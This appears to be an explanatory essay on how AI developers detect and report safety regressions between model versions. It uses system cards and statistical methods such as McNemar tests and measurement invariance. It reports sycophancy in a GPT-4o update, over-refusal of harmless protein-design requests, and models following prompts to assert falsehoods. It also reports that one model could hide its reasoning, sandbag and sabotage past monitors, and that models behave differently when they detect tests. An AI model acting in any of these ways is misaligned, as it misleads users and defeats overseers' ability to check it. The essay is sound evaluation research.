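Most of these declines could be noise individually, but it is less clear that all of them are. Excluding jailbreaks and the two significant categories, the card's safety tables contain 15 comparisons between the two models. The newer model did worse on 12 and better on 3. If nothing had changed and each result were equally likely to move either way, 12 or more declines would occur less than 2% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because three of the 12 started from a perfect score and could not have improved. Without those three, the split is 9 to 3, and chance would produce at least that many declines about 7% of the time. The comparisons also overlap in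 subject, with self-harm appearing in three of the tests. The pattern is suggestive at most, but it is a reason to collect more data before concluding that nothing changed.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

Every drop in that card at least appears in a table or chart. A year earlier, OpenAI had released a model with a regression it had no test for.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It praised them excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this behaviour reached release.

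The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

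Before release, the updated model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users, with some on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

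None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. No one had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether good scores outweighed a few people's unease. It released the update, largely because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

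The trial was a poor check for this fault because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between two replies, and the update had just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a measure of approval. Adding more users would have made that measure more precise without making it a better test for the fault.

OpenAI's testers were right about this update, but that alone doesn't show that the company should have trusted them. It doesn't disclose how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and if they doubt most updates, a vague warning carries little information. Reading replies closely is more useful when the reader knows what to look for, and here nobody had been given that task.

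The fault became apparent within days because the model was very widely used. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how many of them posted screenshots of the fawning replies. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

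Users discover blatant faults in popular products most easily. If the update had flattered only people who described symptoms of mania, for example, far fewer users would have encountered the fault, and those who did would have struggled to recognise it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the evidence was informal. The GPT-5.5 Instant card partly reflects this change. Emotional reliance was still a research topic in May 2025 but had its own score by May 2026. When that score fell, however, OpenAI discounted the fall as not significant. The card has no section on sycophancy, the behaviour that caused the original trouble, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 Instant is more sycophantic than its predecessor.

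### How two companies reported declines in autumn 2026

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a long system card comparing a new model with earlier ones, category by category. The cards differ in how they express uncertainty and how openly they describe declines.

Anthropic puts a margin of error beside most of its safety scores instead of marking the significant changes. It also tests the model in two settings. One is the API, the interface through which other companies build products on the model, with no system prompt. The other is Anthropic's own website, where the company's system prompt applies. The table gives the percentage of safe or appropriate responses from Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1:

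| Test | Fable 5, API | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5, website | Fable 5.1, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all topics | 96.94 ± 0.21 | 94.67 ± 0.73 | 99.54 ± 0.07 | 99.53 ± 0.08 |
| Single requests, disordered eating | 97.88 ± 0.67 | 95.69 ± 0.96 | 99.64 ± 0.24 | 99.43 ± 0.36 |
| Long conversations, child safety | 88 ± 5 | 84 ± 6 | 98 ± 2 | 100 |
| Long conversations, suicide and self-harm | 58 ± 14 | 60 ± 14 | 100 | 94 ± 7 |

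The first row shows a regression that Anthropic found, explained and released. Without a system prompt, unsafe responses to single harmful requests rose from 3.1% to 5.3%. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 mainly with Claude Opus 5, its previous release, and traces most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related details as harm reduction. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but gave specific advice on injecting more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and some public health workers would defend such an answer, so part of the decline may reflect disagreement about what counts as safe.

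The decline nearly disappears on Claude's website, so its users were largely protected. Companies that build their own products on the API get the weaker behaviour unless they add their own instructions, as Anthropic encourages them to do.

One of Anthropic's descriptions conflicts with its margins of error. Anthropic says that the model performed "comparably" to Mythos 5 on disordered eating. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and it also scored 97.88%.) But without a system prompt, the rate of unsafe responses doubled, from 2.1% to 4.3%, and the ranges given by the two margins don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic may have meant that both scores were high, but that isn't what OpenAI means by "comparable".

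In the last row, by contrast, the scores of 58% and 60% have margins of 14 points either way, which are too wide to show whether the model's handling of long conversations about self-harm changed.

Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found problems that didn't show up in the scores. When users shared pictures of their bodies, Fable 5.1 was more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on their health based on their shape or size. Anthropic calls this a minor regression. The experts also noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, though Anthropic doesn't say whether Mythos 5 did the same. Before release, the company changed its website's system prompt to discourage this, which partly worked. The card's opening summary lists other declines, including one in honesty under pressure. Fable 5.1 more readily follows a system prompt that tells it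 to assert something false, if the falsehood seems fairly harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens its safety results by stating that the model performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. One score fell, on hateful requests involving images, but OpenAI discounts the drop as not statistically significant. For one set of jailbreak tests, it does publish 95% confidence intervals. It also warns that the attack prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score worse. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to test how far the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

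The most serious decline in the card, which OpenAI reports prominently and accepts, is that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checks for misconduct partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Astra can control this text better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI released the model with more monitoring than before, arguing that these tests were artificial and that other tests showed Astra to be better behaved.

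That last argument depends partly on the ability that had weakened. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour would explain this, and OpenAI has other results that support that explanation. But a model that discloses less in its reasoning could also receive fewer flags, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

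### What outsiders cannot see

These cards contain many accepted and discounted regressions but almost no unmeasured ones, because a card describes test results and a regression that no test covers can't appear in them. The sycophancy episode is well documented only because users complained loudly enough for OpenAI to publish an explanation. The cards offer no way to tell whether unmeasured regressions are the most common kind or quite rare.

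Regressions that developers catch and fix are also missing from the published record. OpenAI tests many small changes before combining them into an update, and it presumably rejects some for making the model less safe. A company that fixed nine out of ten regressions before release would publish a card showing only the tenth. A detection rate therefore can't be calculated from the published record, which may also make developers look less careful than they are.

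It is also difficult to follow a behaviour across several cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, judges and prompts change. It has also retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models pass nearly everything. Even the old model in a comparison may not be the version customers first received. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 notes that it tested recent snapshots of earlier models. Anthropic likewise re-scores older models whenever it revises a test. These practices are sensible for comparing two models at one point in time, but outsiders cannot reconstruct a long decline unless the company publishes results for several generations side by side, as OpenAI did for the Instant models.

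Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and they increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Anthropic examined its November 2026 model, Mythos 5.2, by inspecting its internal activity during simulated conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a significant choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic's card gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a new version behaves better whenever it detects a test, and detects tests more often, its scores could rise while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same or gets worse.

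Outside testing fills only some of these gaps. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 in-house, but the model's card also describes work by outside organisations. Several of them tried to get past the model's protections against cyberattacks. METR, which evaluates AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the risk from automated AI research remains low. Neither kind of test would show whether the model's replies about self-harm had got worse.

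## What does comparing the two versions item by item show?

Comparing results prompt by prompt shows losses and gains separately, while an average combines them. One run of each version can be enough to show that a whole category got worse. Identifying which individual prompts got worse takes many runs, because a language model often answers the same prompt differently when asked again. Researchers who did repeated runs found real losses even when overall scores rose, though most of them tested knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following rather than safety.

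These methods work without estimating a latent trait, but they require the result on every item, which OpenAI and Anthropic leave out of their system cards.

### Negative flips

The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, imagined an update to photo software that makes fewer mistakes overall but makes new ones on a user's old photos. They measured the problem with the negative flip rate:

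NFR = (items the old version passed and the new version fails) / (all items)

In the running example, 10 of the 60 self-harm prompts are negative flips, a rate of 16.7%.

Negative flips can occur without any change in overall quality. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, switching from one copy to the other would introduce new mistakes on about 5.2% of images. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate successor produced negative flips on 3% of images.

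Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language models. When they retrained BERT, an early language model, with a different random seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of items flipped negatively on four classification tasks. On one of those tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger BERT was only 0.35 points more accurate, and 2.8% of the items flipped negatively.

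Developers can reduce these losses. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained both Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 to choose a plausible ending for a short passage. Accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the items were negative flips. They then trained a small add-on that steered the new model towards the old model's predictions wherever the new model was wrong. The add-on cut negative flips by about 40% and also raised accuracy.

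They also objected that the usual count ignores a change from one wrong answer to another. This omission matters more for safety. If the old version answered a request for weapon instructions vaguely and the new one answers it in full, a judge that marks both replies 0 records no flip.

### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

A count of negative flips is not enough to show a decline, as Yan and colleagues' two equally accurate copies demonstrate. The tester also needs to know whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would produce. These are the developer's results on the self-harm prompts, with one run of each version:

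| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 44 | 10 |
| **Old version unsafe** | 2 | 4 |

The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 Instant, uses only the 12 prompts on which the two versions got different results, known as discordant pairs, and excludes the 48 on which they got the same result. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, describes the same procedure for comparing two models word by word.

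The reasoning starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. Suppose both versions have the same chance p of responding safely to a given prompt. The chance of a loss (safe, then unsafe) is p(1 − p), and the chance of a gain (unsafe, then safe) is (1 − p)p. These are equal whatever the value of p, so each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 10 or more losses in 12 tosses is

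(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019

where 66, 12 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 10, 11 and 12 losses, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences. A split of 10 or more gains would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the figure. The result is p = 0.039, below the customary threshold of 0.05.

If one of the 10 losses had been a win instead, the split would have been 9 to 2, and p would have been 2 × (55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 ≈ 0.065. That one prompt would have changed the developer's report from a significant regression to "comparable" behaviour, in OpenAI's sense of the word. Because the evidence in the two cases is nearly the same, a developer should publish the counts as well as the verdict.

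Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two separate groups, treats 54 out of 60 and 46 out of 60 as if they came from different sets of prompts. It gives p = 0.085 because it allows for the possibility that one version got harder prompts.

The McNemar test can't detect much when few prompts change outcome. Five losses and no gains give p = 0.063, so at least six outcomes in a category must change before p can fall below 0.05. If GPT-5.5 Instant's fall on extremism prompts came from three losses among 53 prompts, the test gives p = 0.25. Even five losses, which would have lowered the score to about 91%, would not have been statistically significant.

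Across all 1,000 prompts, the new version has 36 gains and 10 losses, a difference in its favour with p < 0.001. This overall result can hide a regression on the self-harm prompts, so the developer has to apply the significance test to them separately. Testing many categories also requires a correction for false alarms.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applied the McNemar test to successive versions of Claude. It uses 141 requests for help with protein design, in matched sets of three that describe the same task with a harmless human protein, a protein from a risky organism, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. The researchers ran each prompt five times on each model. Across Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, they found 23 new refusals and no changes in the opposite direction. If both directions were equally likely, all 23 changes would go the same way less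 than once in a million times.

Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were on harmless prompts, so the change was mostly over-refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, and no better at catching the dangerous ones. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same form, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to the service through which they accessed the models, so the change may not lie in the model itself.

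### How an unchanged model appears to change

The McNemar test allows for randomness in the replies when it is used to check a whole category of prompts. Random flips are as likely to be gains as losses, so they make a real decline harder to detect without making false alarms more common. But the test can't identify which of the 10 lost prompts really got worse. If both versions respond safely to a prompt 90% of the time, running each version once has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of producing a loss. On 60 such prompts, the tester should expect 5.4 losses and 5.4 gains even if the model hasn't changed.

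Replies to safety prompts show this kind of instability. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small downloadable models. The runs differed in random seed and in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A judge model sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew replies of more than one kind. With only two categories, the average fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe, or to 11.4% if it counted as safe.

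A single run was less reliable at the higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the most common result over five runs on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, and on 90.3% at temperature 1.

The judge can also cause flips. Larsen found 154 requests to which one Qwen model gave five identical replies at temperature 0. For 9 of these requests, the judge did not put all five replies in the same category.

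Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen model twice on 200 mathematics problems at temperature 0. On the second pass, it failed 9 problems that it had solved on the first and solved 6 that it had failed. Comparing the two passes as if they came from different versions would have shown 9 false regressions.

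The main cause was batching, or processing many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the model's calculations. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues kept 64 requests in progress at once, and 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between passes. When they sent the requests one at a time, only 4 changed.

Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring safety in models trained on their own answers. In a test with 10 harmful requests, this training appeared to lower the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. With 50 requests, the drop disappeared. Even the larger set was unreliable. Three repeats showed falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

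They recommend retesting the unchanged model several times to see how many apparent changes noise produces. One of their measures counted a problem as newly solved if the model had failed it in all 128 earlier attempts and then solved it at least once in 128 more. An unchanged model "newly solved" 7 of 25 problems by this rule. Requiring two successes removed all 7 in that comparison, but across 110 such comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the problems as newly solved. Four evaluations of the unchanged model were too few to estimate this noise reliably, and nine were about enough.

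### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have long faced a similar question when a patient's score on a depression questionnaire falls after therapy, because scores also vary from day to day. In 1991 Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change in a patient's score by the change that measurement error would typically produce.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the index to language models, with a test question in place of the patient. The test had 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli ran each question 10 times on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 10 times on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

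The calculation begins with each question's accuracy, the share of the 10 runs that gave the right answer. The next quantity is reliability, which measures how consistently repeated testing separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Cacioli split the 10 runs at random into two sets of five and correlated the questions' accuracies in one set with those in the other. Five runs are less reliable than ten, so a standard formula adjusts the correlation h upwards:

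r = 2h / (1 + h)

The median over 1,000 random splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Reliability then gives the standard error of measurement, the typical error in one question's accuracy:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of accuracy across the questions. The SEM was 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1. Both versions contribute error to a comparison, so the standard error of the difference combines the two:

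S = √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085

The index is the change in a question's accuracy divided by S. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of unchanged questions will have an index between −1.96 and 1.96, so a value below −1.96 counts as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, this requires accuracy to fall by more than 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, or at least two more wrong answers out of ten. A question that went from nine right answers to six would have an index of −0.3 / 0.085 = −3.5.

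| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The losses depended partly on the subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law.

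For the Llama pair, Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature 0 would have found. The single run missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as reliably changed. Of the 329 questions that flipped in the single run, 83 (25%) were not classed as reliably changed by the index.

These percentages depend on the index being right, and its threshold is too lenient for some questions. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two right answers in about half of comparisons, even if the model hasn't changed. The index would flag every such difference. It underestimates the noise on these questions because it uses one value of S for all 2,000 questions, and both Llama versions were either always right or always wrong on more than half of the 2,000. Some of the 10.3% are therefore likely to be false alarms, and some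 of the 179 "missed" changes may not have been real.

### What a shuffle can show

Shuffling the labels "old" and "new", as Xu and Wu did, can check for false alarms. Statisticians call the range of results from these shuffles a permutation null. If the real data contain more changes than 95% of the shuffles, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Cacioli ran 1,000 shuffles for each pair. For Qwen, the 254 deteriorations did not exceed the limit of 299 set by the shuffles, while the 306 improvements narrowly did. For Llama, Cacioli compares 270 deteriorations with a limit of 229 and concludes that they exceed chance. But the paper also reports a deterioration rate of 10.3%, which is 206 of the 2,000 questions and below the limit. The two counts conflict, so this conclusion is uncertain.

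The limits suggest that this check tested whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the individual changes are real. They are almost exactly what you would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each reliable change, 560 times for Qwen and 426 for Llama. This would happen if each shuffle swapped a question's two accuracies as whole blocks, which randomises the direction of each change but keeps its size.

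Many of Qwen's changes are too large to be noise. The median reliable change was 0.90, equivalent to a fall from 10 correct answers out of 10 to 1 out of 10, and Fisher's exact test gives about p = 0.0001 for a fall of that size. The fact that Qwen did not exceed the limit is therefore weak evidence that its deteriorations aren't real.

Regression to the mean is a subtler source of false losses. An item with an unusually good result the first time tends to do worse the second time, because part of the good result was luck. Of the 187 Llama questions in the analysis on which the old version scored at least 80%, 105 reliably got worse and none improved. Of the 454 on which it scored 20% or less, 163 improved and none got worse.

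Cacioli's selection of questions exaggerated this pattern. It excluded those that both versions always got right, so a question with a perfect old score could remain only if the new version did worse on it. But regression to the mean doesn't easily explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, because it would affect every subject in much the same way.

The same problem arises when a developer builds a regression test from prompts that the old version passed. Suppose the developer keeps the 54 self-harm prompts that the old version answered safely in one run, and each has a 90% chance of a safe response from either version. The new version will fail about five of them by chance, and the test can't show any offsetting gains because the developer has discarded every prompt that the old version failed. Running the old version again on the selected prompts would reveal the problem,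 since it would also fail about five.

### Fifty runs per item

Xu and Wu avoided most of these difficulties when they compared three GPT models. With 50 runs per item, they could test each item separately instead of assuming the same noise for every item.

Xu and Wu compared the two models' counts for each item with Fisher's exact test. A fall from 45 passes to 30, for example, gives a p-value of about 0.001. With 500 items and a threshold of 0.05, up to 25 unchanged items could look significant by chance, so they controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. Their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k/500. This limit is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and 0.006 for the 60th. The procedure then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags every item up to that point. If it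 flags 60 items, no more than about 3 should be false alarms on average.

A flagged item that also met the 20-point minimum counted as reliably improved or regressed. Xu and Wu called any other item practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely between −20 and +20 points, and inconclusive otherwise. These are the results for the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5:

| Test | Change in score | Improved | Regressed | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
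|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (500 items) | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| Mathematics (100 items) | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Instruction-following (300 items) | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |

OpenAI's label "comparable" merges the last two columns. Even after 50 runs per model, Xu and Wu could not classify a quarter of the instruction-following items, and a test with one run per prompt provides far less evidence.

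Their permutation null is also better for detecting changes on individual items. They pooled each item's 100 results and randomly reassigned them to the two models, which removes any real difference between the models on that item. The lack of flagged items in their shuffles is therefore good evidence that the individual regressions are real.

Xu and Wu used this stronger evidence to check how much a single run reveals. They drew one of the 50 replies at random for each item and model. Of the 202 reliable regressions across all nine comparisons, the single draw showed a negative flip on 87, no change on 105, and an apparent gain on 10. It also produced 88 negative flips on items that had not reliably regressed, including 8 that had reliably improved. A developer who investigated every negative flip from one run would miss more than half of the reliable regressions, and about half of the investigations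 would concern items with no established decline.

A reliable regression can still depend on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score dropped by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under a looser rule that allows small differences in format. The drop matters to a company whose software needs an exact format, but a person reading the reply might not notice it.

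### Predicting which items will flip

Repeated runs are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which items are likely to get worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in six pairs of downloadable models. They used two tests each of multiple-choice knowledge, mathematics and programming. The possible signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same text.

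The new model's confidence was the best sign of a negative flip on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it would give a randomly chosen negative flip a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen item without one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one knowledge test, confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 in five of the pairs when they counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. In ordinary use nobody knows which questions the old model answered correctly, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

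Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three examples, the better of two warning signs caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one example, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu picked the signs after seeing the results, so a developer should expect weaker results. Many of the signs also require access to a model's internal calculations, which outside testers of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

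### From knowledge questions to safety prompts

Cacioli, Xu and Wu, and Sheng and Lu did not test safety, so the share of items that regressed in their tests does not carry over to it. Their statistical methods still apply, because the McNemar test and Fisher's test require only pass-or-fail results. The need for repeated runs also applies to safety, since Larsen found unstable results on harmful requests.

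Changes have been more one-sided on the few safety tests with item-level results. The changes in refusals that Weidener and colleagues found all went the same way, and almost all the changes that Feng and colleagues found between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were improvements. Developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests and resist attacks, which may shift responses to many related prompts in the same direction, whereas losses on scattered knowledge questions are more likely to be side effects. Two studies are too few to establish this as a rule.

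Feng and colleagues' results also show what a pass-or-fail comparison can miss. They ran each combination of task and harness four times and counted it as unsafe if the agent caused harm in any run. Both Opus versions were unsafe by this rule on 176 combinations, so the comparison showed no change there, even though the average share of runs that ended in harm fell from 95.0% to 76.6%. It would also have missed an increase in harm of the same size.

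The number of runs a tester needs also depends on the subject. Larsen found that 89% of requests for copyrighted text produced unstable results, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Those 15 were direct requests for harmful content, which small models refuse consistently. Their stable results are a poor guide to long conversations with a distressed person, where the safe response is harder to define.

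Smaller changes also matter in safety testing. Xu and Wu's 20-point threshold is reasonable for exam questions, but under it a prompt that went from 50 safe responses out of 50 to 48 would count as practically equivalent. If thousands of people send similar messages, an unsafe reply to 4% of them is a serious problem. Even 50 safe responses out of 50 can't rule out an unsafe rate of nearly 6%. A tester would need roughly 300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 5% on one prompt. Pooling results from many similar prompts would reduce that number, but only if those prompts measure the same behaviour in both versions.

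## When does a safety test measure two versions in the same way?

A safety test measures two versions in the same way if versions with the same level of safety have the same chance of each result on every prompt. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. A hidden regression violates it, because the new version does worse on some prompts than its general level of safety predicts. So checking for invariance is one way to look for hidden regressions, and it also shows whether the two versions' total scores mean the same thing.

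No published study seems to have applied the standard checks to successive versions of a language model, so the available results come from surveys of people. The checks also assume that safety has a level to compare, and researchers disagree about whether it has one or several.

### The condition

In symbols, measurement invariance requires that

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

where X is the results on the items, θ is the latent trait and G is the group, here the old or the new version. The psychometricians Gideon Mellenbergh and William Meredith gave the condition its modern form, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate Meredith's definition for language models. Once we know a respondent's trait level, knowing which version it is should not help us predict its results.

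If an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 for the old version, an old version with θ = 1 passes it 73% of the time. If the item's difficulty is 1 for the new version, a new version with the same θ passes it only 50% of the time, so the item does not measure the two versions in the same way.

The two versions can meet this condition without being equally safe. If the new version's θ fell to 0 and the difficulty stayed at 0, the new version would also pass 50% of the time. The test would then be working properly, and the lower score would show a real decline in the trait.

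### Four levels of invariance

Analysts rarely check the whole condition at once. They usually start from a linear model of graded scores, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100 for the replies in one category:

score = τ + λθ + error

The loading λ is the number of points the expected score gains when θ rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the previous ones:

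| Level | What must match across versions | What the tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which categories depend on which trait | Only the general pattern of traits |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How θ relates to other things, such as the length of a conversation |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of θ |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | The spread of scores at a given θ |

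Suppose the old version's replies about self-harm get safer as its general caution increases, but the developer trains the new version to follow a fixed script in any crisis. General caution would then hardly affect the new version's self-harm score, so the score's loading on general caution would be close to zero and metric invariance would fail.

A failure of scalar invariance is easier to miss. Suppose the expected self-harm score is 85 + 5θ for the old version and 75 + 5θ for the new one. The loadings match, but the new version scores 10 points lower at every level of θ. If θ is 0 for the old version and 2 for the new one, both score 85. The self-harm score would show no change, although the new version would have scored 95 with the old version's intercept.

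For pass/fail items, discrimination corresponds to the loading and difficulty to the intercept. Strict invariance adds no further requirement for these items, because the probability of passing an item also determines the variance of its results.

Most psychometricians accept scalar invariance as enough for comparing group averages. Comparing two individual respondents takes more, as Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, proves. Every score includes some luck, so the best estimate of a respondent's trait lies between its own score and the average of its group. Two respondents with the same score therefore get different estimates if their groups have different averages. If the test is equally reliable in both groups, the gap between the estimates is

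κ(1 − ω)

where κ is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, and ω is the share of the variance in total scores that the trait accounts for. With κ = 0.5 and ω = 0.9, the gap is only 0.05 standard deviations. With ω = 0.7, it is 0.15. A developer comparing two totals over 1,000 prompts can probably ignore this, but a comparison based on the ten prompts about eating disorders is less safe.

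### How analysts test each level

The analyst first fits a model that gives each group its own loadings and intercepts, then makes the loadings equal across groups, then the intercepts, and then the error variances. These models are nested, meaning that each is a restricted form of the one before, so it can't fit the data better. The analyst therefore tests whether each restriction worsens the fit by more than chance would.

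The likelihood-ratio test answers this with the statistic

2 × (log-likelihood of the freer model − log-likelihood of the restricted model)

If the restriction is true, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are new constraints. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) applies a version of this test to Black and White respondents in four American surveys. In one comparison, requiring equal loadings added three constraints and gave a statistic of 4.08. If the loadings were equal, a value at least that large would occur about 25% of the time, so the test gave no reason to reject metric invariance. Scalar invariance failed in all four surveys, so Black and White respondents with the same estimated level of authoritarianism tended to choose different answers.

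With a large enough sample, this test rejects invariance over even trivial differences, so analysts also look at changes in two measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one that treats the items as unrelated, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and equals 0 for a perfect fit. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) follows a common rule that invariance fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.010 or the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows twice as much change when testing the loadings. These limits are conventions, so a result close to one deserves little confidence.

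Neither index is very well suited to finding a hidden regression. Both describe the fit of the whole test, so a change on 10 prompts out of 1,000 may barely affect them. A safety test could satisfy all four levels by these rules and the regression could still go unnoticed, as it can with an average score.

### Partial invariance

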